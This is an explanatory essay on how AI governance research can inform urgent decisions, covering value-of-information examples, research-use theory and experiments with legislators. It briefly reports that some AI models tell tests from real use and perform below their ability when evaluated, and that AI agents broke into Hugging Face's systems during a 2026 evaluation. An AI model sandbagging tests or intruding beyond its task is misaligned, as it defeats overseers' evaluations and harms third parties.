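# Can AI governance research improve urgent decisions, and how can its effect be judged?

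## AI governance research and the decisions it is meant to inform

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and choices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers hope to inform the people who make those choices. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) counts policy and research efforts to make AI go well as part of AI governance, alongside norms and institutions. In an earlier essay with the same main title, Dafoe (2020) listed the people whose decisions such research should help: AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state.

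Some of these people face urgent decisions, meaning they have to choose before anyone can gather the facts that would settle the matter. A decision can be urgent even when the deadline is far off, if the facts would take longer to gather. A legislature with a year to vote on AI and employment may be making an urgent decision, because the effects on jobs could take a decade to appear. An engineer with two hours to decide whether to restart a server is not making an urgent decision if the log that explains the fault takes ten minutes to read. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI for policymakers, call the government version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society open to serious harm.

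### Who does the research and what they produce

The *International AI Safety Report* draws on a fair cross-section of the field. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, works at the Université de Montréal. His co-writers include academics at Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, and staff of think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied much of the secretariat. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build leading AI models.

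Researchers inside companies are closest to many of the decisions. Dafoe left the Centre for the Governance of AI for Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he could have more effect inside the company, where he better understood the choices its leaders faced and could advise more of those leaders. But company researchers are less independent. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the people best placed to see harm from AI products work for firms with financial and reputational reasons to play it down. They collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 795 came from six US universities and 383 from five companies. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation.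 Their definition of governance research is broad and mostly technical, so these figures are weak evidence about legal or policy work.

There is a good case for including technical work in AI governance research. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found requirements that assumed tools nobody had yet built. For instance, governments wanted developers to report large training runs but had no method for verifying whether a run was under way. Building that method contributes as much to governance as drafting the reporting rule.

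AI governance research takes several forms. Forecasters give a probability or a range for a future event, often by pooling the judgements of several experts. In a risk assessment, analysts trace how a harm could happen, then estimate how likely and how bad it would be. Evaluators test an AI model by setting it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and recording how well it does. They may also try to get past its safeguards as an attacker would, which is called red-teaming. Lawyers work out whether an agency already has the power to act, and others draft rules that an official can adopt or amend.

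*Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, sorts the field's output into work that clarifies problems, work that identifies who could act and by what means, and work that proposes policy. At that time, the organised literature on the nature of the problem was larger than the literature on concrete proposals, which makes it less useful to officials who must act within a week. The reviewer estimated that the survey captured at best about 70% of the relevant work and noted that a significant part of it remains unpublished, so anyone who tries to measure the effect of this research starts with an incomplete record.

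### What the decider does not know

Which of these products would help depends on what the decision-maker lacks. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot.

One of Knight's examples of measurable risk is bursting champagne bottles. The producer knows roughly what share will burst, so the loss is an ordinary business cost. A hypothetical AI case is a city chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a year about parking permits. Past checks found errors in 2% of its answers. The manager cannot tell which answers will be wrong, but she can expect about a thousand errors a year and hire staff to correct them. Further research would refine the error rate but probably not change her plan.

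Suppose a health minister must decide whether a hospital network may let a new kind of AI system write prescriptions. Five experts put the chance of a serious failure in the first year at anything from one in a thousand to one in five, and because nothing like the system has been used anywhere, there are no past cases to check their estimates against. The probabilities themselves are uncertain, as they are in much of the debate about advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind about an AI system. Research may narrow the experts' range, or identify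 a choice that would be tolerable anywhere within it, but it cannot supply years of missing experience before the minister has to decide.

A third kind of ignorance has a simpler remedy. Suppose a regulator must rule by Friday on an AI tool that reads X-rays. A month ago the maker's engineers found that the tool misses fractures in small children and recorded it in an internal file, but nobody at the regulator knows the file exists. Knight illustrates this situation, though for another purpose, with two men and an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours, while the other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet, the first man must treat the colours as equally likely, although the other has a better figure.

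In AI policy, the information a decision needs often exists but is held by someone else. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Strauss and colleagues add records of user interactions and reports of safety incidents to the list. Information can also fail to travel in the other direction, when a published study goes unread. This kind of ignorance offers the most hope for urgent decisions, because passing on a fact usually takes less time than discovering one. But outside researchers cannot pass on what they are unable to see, so when developers withhold information, a duty to disclose it would do more good than another paper.

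### Hours, weeks and months

Every choice has a decision window, the period in which new information can still change it. The window can close well before any announcement, for example once a minister has privately promised allies a particular result.

If a company learns that intruders are using its model to attack hospitals, it has hours to decide whether to shut the model down. Nobody can produce a study in that time, so the company has to rely on what is already available, such as earlier test results, a plan written in advance, or a specialist it can reach quickly. Dafoe's asset-decision model, in which research builds up assets for later decisions to draw on, counts competent advisers among those assets for this sort of reason. Other decisions take days. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its newest models, three days after the company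 had released one of them to the public, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

In a few weeks, researchers can do only limited new work. Testers can run existing tests on a new model, lawyers can write an opinion on existing legal powers, and analysts can summarise published research, but there is no time to follow users for a year. Rushed testing that finds no problems is also weaker evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, because testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

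A decision that can wait several months gives researchers time for better work, such as an audit, a new experiment, or a Delphi exercise, in which a panel of experts works towards a consensus through successive questionnaires. An agency also has time to draft a rule and ask the public to comment on it. But the technology may have changed by the time the rule takes effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, about a year after the first, and drew on evidence published before December 2025. It notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

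### How deciders use research

The usual terms for how officials use research go back to Carol Weiss, who studied the role of social research in US government. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she distinguished seven ways of thinking about research use. Later researchers commonly work with three.

Research has an instrumental use when a finding directly changes a particular decision, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about using research. Bengio and colleagues describe a very direct case: in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

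Conceptual use is slower. Findings gradually change how people understand a problem, often without anyone remembering where an idea came from. A minister who once read about companies cutting corners on safety to beat their rivals may, years later, open a crisis meeting by asking what the competitors are doing. Weiss observed in 1977 that government officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. Carrie Conaway, whose career has focused on connecting research and policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

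In symbolic use, people cite findings to justify a decision they have already made. For example, an agency that has decided to ban a product might look for a study to cite in its press release. Officials can also point to ongoing research as a reason to wait, which amounts to choosing inaction when the decision is urgent.

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the common picture of research use, in which one person starts with a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies the result. This picture fits urgent decisions especially badly, because a hurried official has little time to search and seldom decides alone. If conceptual use is as common as Conaway believes, the research that influences an urgent decision may be something the official absorbed years earlier and will not cite.

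### Influence and improvement

Whether research influenced a decision depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the research. Suppose a think tank urges a company to delay a new model, and the company delays it by a month. The advice made no difference if the company would have delayed anyway because its data centre was not ready, or if another institute would have given the same warning a day later. The advice coming before the delay does not prove that it influenced the company, and neither does the company's thanks in its announcement.

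Research can also influence a decision for the worse. Suppose testers report that a model cannot write working attack code, and a government lifts a restriction because of their report. If the testers gave the model far too little time for the task, a fault that any competent reviewer would have spotted, their work led the government to a worse decision. Real testers face problems that are harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that in experiments some have performed below their true ability when under evaluation.

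Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, regardless of how it turned out. In Knight's urn example, a man who knows that three in four balls are red should bet on red at even odds, though he will lose a quarter of the time. His neighbour, who knows only the colours, may bet on black and win by luck. Decision quality also depends on what a person could have found out. If the neighbour had time to ask about the proportions and didn't, he chose worse than his ignorance alone would suggest. If the bet closed before he could ask, not knowing the proportions doesn't count against his decision.

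The EU's AI Act, which governments approved in 2024, is a harder case. As quoted by Reuel and colleagues, it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Until then, AI models had improved largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data with more computing power, so the amount of computation used in training was a reasonable sign of what a model could do. Since then, more of the gains have come from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation while a model is answering. Bengio and colleagues think this may weaken thresholds based on training computation. If the EU's threshold ends up missing dangerous models, that alone will not prove that the legislators chose badly. It would also matter whether they could have foreseen the change and whether they made the number easy to revise.

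### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether research improves urgent decisions, and they have different limits. With theory, researchers can work out when information should change a choice, but not how often officials face such a choice. Experiments that give evidence to some officials at random and withhold it from others come closest to showing what would have happened without it, though only for choices that experimenters can arrange. Studies of people who receive advice under time pressure help show whether haste makes them use it badly, but these people may have little in common with ministers or chief executives. Citations, public comments and interviews can establish that research reached someone and what that person says about it. However, symbolic use can leave much the same record as real influence. In past crises, experts advised governments when the stakes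 were real, and the outcomes are now known, but no one can observe what would have happened without the experts. The AI decisions of 2026 match the question most closely, but the public record of them is still thin and many of their consequences have yet to arrive.

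## Theories of how research could help with an urgent decision

### What a test result is worth

Information can improve a decision only if it could lead someone to choose differently. Economists measure this improvement with the value of information, the expected gain from deciding with the information instead of without it. Learning also takes time and money that could go into acting. Flaig and Houy (2022), in *Optimal epidemic control under uncertainty*, study that trade-off for vaccination, where health officials must divide resources between learning about a disease and fighting it.

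In an invented example, a regulator must decide whether to restrict a new AI model. The model has a 0.2 probability of causing serious harm, which would be a loss to society of 100 units. Restricting it would prevent the harm but lose 30 units of benefits. Leaving it unrestricted has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, which is less than the certain loss of 30, so without more information she should not restrict it.

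Now suppose that researchers can offer her a test that catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The probability that the model is harmful and the test flags it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability that the model is safe and the test flags it anyway is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So two in three flagged models are harmful, and she should restrict a model that the test flags. Only about 5% of unflagged models are harmful, and she should leave those alone. If she follows the test, she pays 30 with probability 0.24 and suffers the harm from a missed model with probability 0.04:

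0.24 × 30 + 0.04 × 100 = 11.2

The test cuts her expected loss from 20 to 11.2, a gain of 8.8. A perfect test would cut it to 6, because she would restrict only the harmful models. Research into whether this model is harmful can therefore reduce her expected loss by at most 14.

The result still has to reach the regulator before her deadline, and she has to act on it. If the probability that it arrives in time is 0.5, and the probability that she then acts on it is 0.4, the gain falls to 8.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.76. This assumes that a late or ignored result does no harm and that she leaves the model alone, as she would have done without the research.

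A less accurate test can be worth nothing. Restriction makes sense only if the probability of harm is above 0.3, since 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the test caught 80% of harmful models but wrongly flagged half of the safe ones, a flag would raise the probability only to about 0.29, so the regulator should leave the model alone whether or not the test flags it.

### Speed against accuracy

The UK's Food Standards Agency notes that officials make complex policy decisions in days, weeks or at most a few months, which is very fast by academic standards. Researchers can respond by giving up some accuracy for speed. Suppose a quicker test catches 70% of harmful models and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones. If the regulator always had it and always followed it, it would gain her 6.2, compared with 8.8 from the slower test. But if it arrives in time with probability 0.9 and she follows it with probability 0.4,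 it is worth 6.2 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 2.2, which is more than the slower test's 1.76. An even less accurate test, which caught 60% of harmful models and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones, would be worth less than the slower test even if it always arrived in time.

Researchers may not have to choose between a quick assessment and a fuller study. *Providing policy makers with timely advice*, an article in development economics, proposes that they deliver a provisional assessment early and offer the fuller study later. In its mathematical model, the policymaker knows more about when the decision will be made, and the researcher knows more about whether a project is worthwhile. The early assessment starts an exchange between them, which on average makes a correct decision more likely than a single report at the end of the research. In the regulator's case, having the quick test first with the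 slow one to follow would be worth about 2.8.

The International Growth Centre's *Can drawing on preliminary findings boost the impact of evidence on policymaking?* describes how researchers provisionally assessed a proposal in Ghana to offer remedial classes to children who had failed a school-leaving exam. A randomised trial could have taken years, so they used results from similar programmes abroad and data on Ghanaian wages to estimate the benefits. They found that the classes would pay for themselves under a wide range of assumptions. However, an ambitious official could use a provisional assessment to push through a pet project even when the researchers have asked for more time, and heeding the research would then make the decision worse.

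The regulator in the example decides alone, but most officials have to convince colleagues. *Evidence for policy-makers* (Lammers, Pattyn, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) simulates how a group of policymakers takes up new evidence. It starts from the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which each person's opinion is a number. In the standard version, everyone moves in each round to the average of the opinions close enough to their own. Suppose three officials put the chance that an AI model is dangerous at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and each listens only to colleagues within 0.2 of their own view. The officials at 0.2 and 0.3 will settle on 0.25, and the one at 0.8 will never move.

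In a simulation, Lammers and colleagues introduced evidence into such a group at different times and with different degrees of certainty. They also varied the group's size, its members' starting opinions and open-mindedness, and the urgency of the decision. They ran the simulation for two illustrative cases, intelligence analysts looking for terrorist activity and inspectors checking chicken meat. In both, evidence had to come early to convince people. Greater certainty did not even partly make up for lateness, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Even fairly certain evidence did not convince everyone.

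How far this applies to real governments depends on the simulation's assumptions. Kellner, in *Do research findings need to be timely to influence policy making?*, points out that the simulated policymakers all have equal power, and that real people often do not know how uncertain the evidence is. A minister who can overrule her committee might act on a late finding that would never have persuaded the committee. The simulation also measures whether policymakers accept evidence, not whether they decide well, and early evidence may be wrong. Lammers and colleagues present the model as a way to generate hypotheses. Interviews offer some support for the importance of timing. In a study that Kellner reviews, researchers interviewed 18 policymakers about the US opioid epidemic, and one said that more rigour meant more time and that being "directionally correct" was enough.

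### What research leaves behind

If evidence has to come early, researchers have to start before they know the exact decision. The asset-decision model, which Dafoe set out in 2020, is a theory of how such research helps. He lists assets that decision-makers can draw on later, including technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

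People disagree about which of these assets matter most. In what Dafoe calls the product model, the value of research lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. He thinks this suits research on COVID-19 vaccines, where everyone knew what the finished product should do. In the field-building model, which he prefers for AI governance, most of the value comes from the people involved gaining expertise and authority, getting to know one another and training newcomers. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He still advises researchers to aim for good papers, much as governments award science grants on the merits of each project while counting on the grants to produce trained people and new firms.

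In the regulator's case, a trusted adviser would mainly raise the chance that she takes the test result into account. An adviser who already knows the subject can also explain a result within the hour, so it is more likely to reach her in time to affect the decision. If both probabilities rose to 0.8, the same test would be worth about 5.6 instead of 1.76.

The 80% figure is Dafoe's own estimate, and he gives no data for it. He says he has learnt a great deal about the international control of AI that he finds hard to write down but could apply to a new situation. He also points to the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, whose fate depended on bargains and personalities that nobody could have planned for. Both are reasons to think that expertise matters, but neither supports a specific figure. Dafoe was also leading a research centre that trained people for the field,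 so the estimate favoured the kind of work he was doing.

It is also unclear what a percentage would mean here, because the regulator's gain is the product of accuracy, timing and attention. The adviser has nothing to pass on without the test, and the regulator may never look at the test unless the adviser passes it on, so there is no single correct way to divide the 1.76 between the test and the adviser. The estimate is easier to defend as advice on where to direct the next grant, since a funder can still ask whether another paper or another trained adviser would do more good.

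Dafoe's own footnotes give further reason to doubt the figure for urgent decisions. He writes that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem becomes clearer, more urgent and more in need of a written solution. In the extreme case, people may have to draft the constitution of an important new institution, though he thinks the drafters' unwritten knowledge would still be critical. The written product may therefore account for well over 20% of the value when a decision is due next week.

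Dafoe also predicts that any attempt to plan the international control of AI many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail", but he thinks it is worth trying because the planners learn what could go wrong. His prediction is plausible for a diplomatic problem that depends on which countries are powerful, what they fear and how the technology develops. It is weak evidence about simpler plans. A hospital's written procedure for switching off a faulty AI system depends on far fewer unknowns and will be useful to staff.

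### Preparing the choice in advance

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how officials come to consider a prepared proposal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that flow largely separately. Officials notice some problems and overlook others. Specialists work on proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. When the streams come together, a policy window opens, and for a while officials will seriously consider a change they would have ignored before. A policy window is different from a decision window, which concerns a choice someone already has to make.

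Suppose hackers use an AI model to shut down a large port. A team that two years earlier had drafted a rule on reporting such attacks, with costs and a legal basis, can give it to the minister the next morning, while a team that starts after the attack may finish when she has turned to other matters. Preparing early makes the work more likely to arrive in time and gives the minister an option she would not otherwise have. Kellner cites a review of research use in legislatures in which 6 of 21 studies found that it helped to have research available when a window opened. But a hurried minister may adopt a proposal because it is ready, even if it suits the problem badly. Kingdon's theory also explains past windows much better than it predicts the next one, so specialists may prepare for a window that never opens.

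People can make a decision in advance through an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several AI companies have published promises of this kind. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, suggests that regulators could write rules in the same form, which would have no effect until the condition was met. Such a promise can attract people who disagree about how likely the danger is, because those who think it will never appear expect never to have to act. Researchers have to find a condition worth watching for and a reliable way to detect it.

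The regulator is more likely to restrict a model that the test flags if she has promised to do so. Raising that probability from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the value of the test to 3.52, assuming the result still arrives in time in half of cases. But a promise can also bind her to a bad test. With the test that wrongly flags half of the safe models, she would ignore the result if she were free to choose, and her expected loss would be 20. If she had promised to follow it, her expected loss would be 20.8, which is worse than having no test. A company or government can also break its promise if keeping it proves expensive.

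These calculations all assume a 0.2 probability of harm, but in practice experts may disagree widely about the figure. Methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty allow for this disagreement. Analysts build a computer model that links the things they are unsure of, the available policies and the outcomes people care about, then run it for thousands of possible futures. They look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of those futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. They also look for the conditions in which that policy would fail.

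Suppose experts' estimates of the probability of harm range from 0.05 to 0.6. The regulator also has a middle option, a staged release, which costs 17 and prevents four-fifths of the harm. The table shows the expected loss from each choice. The last column shows each choice's largest regret, which is the most its expected loss could exceed that of the best choice at any probability in the range.

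| Choice | Loss at 0.05 | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 5 | 20 | 60 | 31 |
| Staged release | 18 | 21 | 29 | 13 |
| Restrict the model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

At a probability of 0.2, leaving the model alone is slightly better than a staged release. If the regulator does not trust that figure, the staged release is the safer choice, because it is never much worse than the best option. She can reach this conclusion without a test result, so it matters less whether one arrives in time. But someone must have built the computer model beforehand, and she has to accept the experts' range. If the range went no higher than 0.1, leaving the model alone would be best at every probability in it. People who disagree about the probability of harm may also disagree about the range.

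### How much evidence to wait for

Even a well-prepared decision-maker has to judge when she knows enough to act. This is the evidence dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues say arises because AI changes quickly while evidence about it arrives slowly. They respond by setting out what scientists know and where the gaps are, without making policy recommendations. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the dilemma more starkly in its *Preliminary Report*, saying that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that the chance to act may have passed before that evidence becomes clear.

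Such evidence can date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear path to regaining it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By September, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio was saying as co-chair of the UN panel that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The two judgements do not flatly contradict each other, because people eventually stopped the agents and the panel uses a broader definition of losing control. But a legislator who relied on the February assessment would have had to reconsider it within months.

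Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sums up the two extremes of the debate as "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". Winter and Bullock cite the writer Adam Thierer as someone close to the first. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments mostly enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Supporters of this view can point to a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They can also point to critics of nuclear regulation, who argue that it kept countries burning dirtier fuels and so caused many deaths.

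People who favour acting before the evidence is conclusive often appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form requires developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it. They worry that conclusive evidence of a catastrophe may come only from the catastrophe itself. Governments have waited too long before. *Evidence, What Evidence?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that most European governments put off action against COVID-19 until the damage was very difficult to control. *AI Safety* (2026), a position paper, insists that for AI "later" has already arrived. To get evidence sooner, it proposes that countries collect it from AI systems in a common format and let trusted organisations combine it, because no single country or organisation sees enough failures and near misses to spot every new risk.

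Two people can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about whether to wait. In the regulator's case, restriction makes sense above a probability of 0.3. If the harm would cost 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to 0.03, and much weaker evidence would justify restriction. The decision also depends on how easily each mistake can be undone. A needless rule does little damage if the regulator can drop it after a year, but laws are often hard to repeal. Waiting is safer when harm would build up slowly and visibly than when it could strike all at once.

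Winter and Bullock think that governments can avoid much of this dilemma. They want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate later. AI developers would have to report safety information, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would hire more technical experts and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. In the US, Congress would increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and give it a firmer legal basis. All this takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. These preparations would give the regulator more accurate tests and quicker results. A well-informed agency might also find a narrower restriction that costs less than 30.

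Some of these measures would take little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also make a good case for letting agencies update definitions. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature could have passed a new bill.

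Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They say a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the money even with a 95% chance of wasting it. That is true only if the benefit would be very large, and they do not estimate how much any particular decision would improve. The same argument would support almost any project with a small chance of helping. Having the capacity to regulate also does not settle when to use it. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, says he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to need regulation, or that agencies will never abuse their new powers. He and Winter also do not call for much broader emergency powers because they fear abuse, although a government might want those powers in a sudden crisis.

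### When politics decides

The main objection to all these theories is that interests and politics decide urgent matters regardless of the research. A government that relies on an AI company for jobs or weapons may refuse to restrict the company's model even if the test result is clear. In the regulator's case, the chance that she heeds the test would then be zero, so the test would have no value.

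The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* summarises experiments in which politicians interpreted information to fit the attitudes they already held. Giving them more evidence made this bias stronger. *Fostering evidence-informed policymaking*, from Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ), notes that the main argument over tobacco has long been about how to see the problem. Opponents of regulation treat smoking as a personal choice and tobacco as an economic good, while supporters treat smoking as an epidemic, so more data on lung disease would not settle the argument.

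The usual reply is that research affects which options politicians have. Suppose a minister will reject any measure that costs industry more than 20, whatever the test shows, so she will never agree to a restriction that costs 30. If engineers have already developed a safeguard that prevents the harm for 10, she can adopt it without changing her mind. The expected loss then falls from 20 to 10, a larger gain than the 8.8 that the test would bring to a regulator who always received the result in time and followed it.

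This reply is persuasive when the decision-maker wants to prevent the harm, or at least does not object to preventing it. A company whose model is helping criminals attack hospitals usually wants the attacks to stop and needs to know how to stop them. The reply is weaker when every effective option threatens someone powerful. Interested parties can also influence which options exist. Oliver (2022) argues in *How Policy Appetites Shape …* that what policymakers want from evidence affects what researchers produce, so work outside the prevailing view of a problem gets less support. If AI companies pay for most of the research on safeguards, ministers may hear a lot about the safeguards those companies prefer.

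An option can also be available and popular but still not be adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a larger government role in testing AI models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan devotes a section to it. Winter and Bullock found almost nobody who publicly opposed more testing. Yet when they wrote in April 2026, a Senate bill to set up a federal testing programme had no serious chance of passing. A proposal needs politicians who will put time and favours into getting it passed, and they can agree that it is a good idea without doing so.

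## Experiments on whether officials respond to research

Randomised experiments on officials can test how far politics overrides evidence. With enough officials, the group that receives a piece of research should otherwise be similar to the group that does not, so if the two later behave differently, the research is the most likely cause. But experimenters have measured very different kinds of behaviour. Getting an official to open a fact sheet is much easier than changing what a city does, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

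### Emails to legislators about AI

Schiff and Schiff ran such an experiment on AI policy itself, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, for instance about competition between the US and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

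Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the further material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference is too small to show that stories work better.

Both figures are relative increases, so the absolute change could be large or small. A 28% rise might take engagement from 5% of offices to 6.4%, or from 25% to 32%. For comparison, in the Danish field experiment *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, more than 6,000 candidates received an email inviting them to read a tailored report. About 27% opened the report when the email highlighted statistics on a problem, and almost as many did when it highlighted public opinion. An unsolicited email from a think tank may well do worse.

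A click is also weak evidence of influence on a decision. A staff member may have clicked the link, and nobody knows whether that person read the fact sheet, mentioned it to the legislator or changed anyone's mind. The control email linked only to the think tank's own website, so part of the difference in clicks may have arisen because the fact sheet was a more interesting link. The experiment does show that research can get a busy office's attention, which it needs before it can have any other effect.

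*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails, although the others arguably need outside information most. Legislators were also more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. In both parties, emails about ethical harm got as much engagement as emails about economic competition. The parties may respond differently now. *How new issues become polarized* (Schiff) notes that early AI policymaking in the US looked bipartisan, but that later developments raise the question of whether it will stay that way.

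### Briefings and public positions

The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured an outcome closer to a decision, which was whether legislators publicly supported a bill by cosponsoring it. In 2015, he joined a southern state legislature as an unpaid intern for its veterans' caucus, as he explains on the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and drew four of them at random for each of about 75 legislators. Each legislator got a short research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. Briefing legislators on a bill raised the share who cosponsored it by about 5 percentage points. This was a relative increase of roughly 60%, because few legislators cosponsor any given bill.

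One of the bills shows why a short briefing could make a difference. The state paid college scholarships only up to a fixed number of course credits. Students training to be military officers took extra classes, so they used up their credits and lost the money a semester or two before graduating. A legislator could easily be unaware of this but could understand it in a minute. Passing a law is harder than winning cosponsors, though, and the bill to exempt the extra classes failed because the state did not have the money to spare.

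Zelizer returned in 2016 to see whether the information spread. Legislators there shared offices in pairs, so he could check whether briefing one affected the other. He estimates that the effect on the office mate was about 60% as large as on the person he briefed. Christian Fong, another political scientist on the podcast, found something similar in Congress without running an experiment. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills began voting with the member slightly more often on the committee's subjects, about four more times per session. A researcher who informs one respected legislator may therefore reach several others.

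The effect of a briefing can depend on who gives it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an experiment in the 2016 session in which a staffer for the veterans' caucus and an outside advocate gave the same information to different legislators, chosen at random. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after adjustment for chance differences in the bills. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. He was a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, so lack of access does not explain the result.

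Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a north-eastern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. None had a detectable effect either, and in one, no legislators tweeted, whether or not a lobbyist had contacted them. These results are weaker evidence against lobbying, since an email is easy to ignore and a legislator may support a budget item without tweeting about it. The contrast between the staffer and the advocate is stronger evidence, although it rests on only about 50 legislators. Camp and colleagues think legislators are wary of information from people who want something from them. If so, a test result may persuade a minister when her own staff explain it, but not when the company that built the model does. This fits Dafoe's emphasis on trusted advisers.

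Few people oppose helping veterans, so these bills are a poor test of whether officials accept evidence that hurts their own side. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tried to test this with a national survey that showed state and local policymakers in the US established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats, and officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence in both cases. However, agreeing with experts in a survey has no consequences for politicians, and they may still vote with their party.

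### What cities did with their own evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort and colleagues, 2021) tested whether evidence changes what governments do, through two experiments with a total of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learnt them. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters to use. This raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. The policy was easy to adopt, since it was cheap, likely to bring in money and already drafted, but hearing about the research did not lead most of these mayors to adopt it.

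DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied whether governments adopt evidence they produce themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments apply psychology. City staff randomly assigned residents to receive different versions of a letter or online message, for example to see whether simpler wording would get more people to pay a traffic fine. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. From March 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had kept using a version from the trial, and in 27% of cases it had.

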